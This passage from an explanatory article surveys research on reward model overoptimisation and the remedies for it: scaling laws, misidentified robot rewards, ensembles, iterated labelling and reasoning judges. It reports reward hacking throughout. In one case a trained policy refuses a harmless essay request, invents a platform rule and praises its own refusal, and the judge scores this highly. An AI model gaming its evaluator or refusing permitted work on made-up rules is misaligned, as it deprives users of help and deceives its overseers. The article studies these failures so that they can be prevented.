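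Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues give two main reasons why true quality falls behind the proxy's score, one of which is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because the other point is error. But expected true quality still rises with the score, however long the search continues, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline in true quality.

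The other reason is poor extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the search then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to such failures. A smaller b therefore suggests a reward model that extrapolates better to the unfamiliar answers that optimising against it produces.

### More parameters and more comparisons

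As proxies grew larger, b shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Proxies of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

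Gao and colleagues did not find a tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the search may use. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. The comparisons contain only limited information about which answers are good, so once K exceeds roughly log M, more searching brings no further gain and may do harm.

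The experiments varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score fitted the square root of log M closely (R² of 0.95 to 0.99). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but both rules imply steeply diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule, gaining as much again as was gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

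Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to locate each peak. A developer with only the proxy would have to guess where to stop optimising.

### Accurate judges that train bad behaviour

A reward model can rank held-out examples almost perfectly and still be a poor objective to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They mixed random actions into an expert's behaviour to get runs of varying quality, then trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task.

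| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones. In the reaching task, the bad policies averaged 45.0 and the good ones 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned rewards successfully, and the policies were bad because those rewards were wrong.

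The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training runs, faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher rewards, and the reward model learned this correlation. The optimised arm then spun much faster than the arms in those runs. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so it gave its highest scores to a spoon moving behind the patient's head.

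Larger networks did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues measured how far the rewards learned by a smaller and a larger network were from the true reward, with 0 meaning equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer on the training states (0.210 compared with 0.233) but further away on the states that reinforcement learning visited (0.707 compared with 0.598). This differs from Gao and colleagues' results, perhaps because Gao and colleagues' networks started from pretrained language models.

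The study did not include a cloned policy, but Tien and colleagues mention earlier findings that cloned policies can also rely on misleading features and do worse when given more information. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, gives another reason why faulty rewards go unnoticed. Most studies test only the policy trained alongside the reward, but some rewards fail to train a new policy from scratch, as in the EvIL experiments.

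### Why a small average error can cost everything

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a robot makes a single choice among many actions with true rewards from 0 to 1. One useless action, with a reward of 0, makes up a thousandth of the data. The reward model scores it at 1.1 and gets every other action exactly right, so its average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. A search for the highest score picks the useless action every time. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is then 1, the worst possible. A cloned policy that chose the useless action once in a thousand times, and the best action otherwise, would have an average regret of only 0.001.

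There is a guarantee, but it depends on the rarest action. If every action makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, then

regret ≤ ε / p

The search picks a worse action over the best one only if the errors on those two actions add up to at least the regret. Those two errors contribute at least p times their sum to the average error, so the regret is at most the average error divided by p. In the example, this bound is 0.0011/0.001 = 1.1, just above the actual regret.

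A low enough error therefore ensures low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, an action can be rare enough in the data to allow high regret. A language model can write so many different answers that almost all of them make up a negligible share of any dataset, so the guarantee is useless for language models. Test accuracy has the same weakness when the test examples come from the same source as the training data, because the answers that a search will find are almost absent from both.

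### What the remedies achieve

The most common remedy is a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting policy, as DPO also does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty.

Other researchers also found that the penalty has limited value. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) could prevent overoptimisation with a penalty alone only by making it so strong that it clearly reduced the final gold score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried four strengths with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented severe overoptimisation. Tien and colleagues penalised their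 robots for leaving the training distribution, which they estimated with another network. Performance got even worse, apparently because the robots learned to exploit that network too.

An *ensemble* tries to detect the reward model's errors instead. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. In this invented example, one of the five greatly overrates answer A:

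| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Answer B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean picks A, and the two cautious rules pick B.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. When the reward models chose among up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but using the mean still led to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong.

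With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a small KL penalty stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on the wrong labels needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

Ensembles can only detect errors on which their members disagree. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, so they may well share some mistakes. If all five had learned to overrate apologies, even the lowest of their scores for an apologetic response would be too high.

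### Fresh labels on current answers

The third remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy.

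After the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive scores even at high KL divergence. The best results came from training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds, which also gave it four times as much data. But using only the latest 1,000 pairs still worked much better than the first round had, so the improvement came from fresher labels as well as more of them.

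The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains from their curve. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score should be

R = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The second round then adds 0.69·b·d, and the fourth adds only 0.29·b·d. The value of a stays the same in the formula, so fresh labels would not remove the losses from ordinary noise.

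The starting policy for each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues started from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, an overoptimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, reward misidentification persisted through 50 rounds of new comparisons.

Fresh labels improve the reward model in the regions the policy reaches, which a KL penalty does not do, but they require new judgements. An imitation policy can also benefit from new labels, as in DAgger.

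### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues tested this with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models to predict its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these models gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. They then used each Qwen3 judge to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

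For each judge, the table shows how well it agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold score changed when a policy was trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct score with written criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no examples from the gold judge | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
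| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would withstand optimisation. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and one of the two with the lowest seemed to succeed. Larger direct-scoring judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but all eventually failed. Judges that reasoned at greater length produced better policies according to the gold judge. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse, though less severely.

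A Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. It refused, stating that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then printed an end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule that prohibited exactly this request. The gold judge gave this answer 9 out of 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected.

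The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 was the judge and this policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it from working. Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool.

The rising gold score was therefore misleading. The reasoning judges had copied the gold judge well enough to share its weaknesses, and the policy learned to exploit them. When a gold model shares a mistake with the proxy, exploiting that mistake raises the gold score without improving quality, so experiments that use gold models may underestimate overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that a judge with more reasoning ability is not necessarily more robust to optimisation.

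### Actions the demonstrator would avoid

The invented rule against essays illustrates a simple argument that imitation is safer. Optimising a reward gives the policy an incentive to find actions that a demonstrator would avoid whenever the reward model overrates them, but cloning does not. Human demonstrators would be unlikely to refuse to write a harmless essay and then praise themselves for refusing, but the policy learned to do this because it scored well.

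The argument covers only what training encourages, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. A robot trained to imitate demonstrators can still drift off course as its mistakes accumulate, and break a glass that no demonstrator would have broken. Imitation can also generalise in harmful ways even when there is no reward to exploit. Ren and colleagues' models became much more willing to answer harmful requests after being trained to copy worked solutions to mathematics problems.

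The search method determines how much a cloned policy still protects against harmful answers once a reward model is added. Suppose the policy writes a particular kind of harmful answer once in a million attempts. Best-of-16 will output such an answer at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model always scores it highest, because the policy has to write it before the reward model can choose it. With 60,000 answers per prompt, the limit rises to 6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so a once-rare answer can become the usual one.
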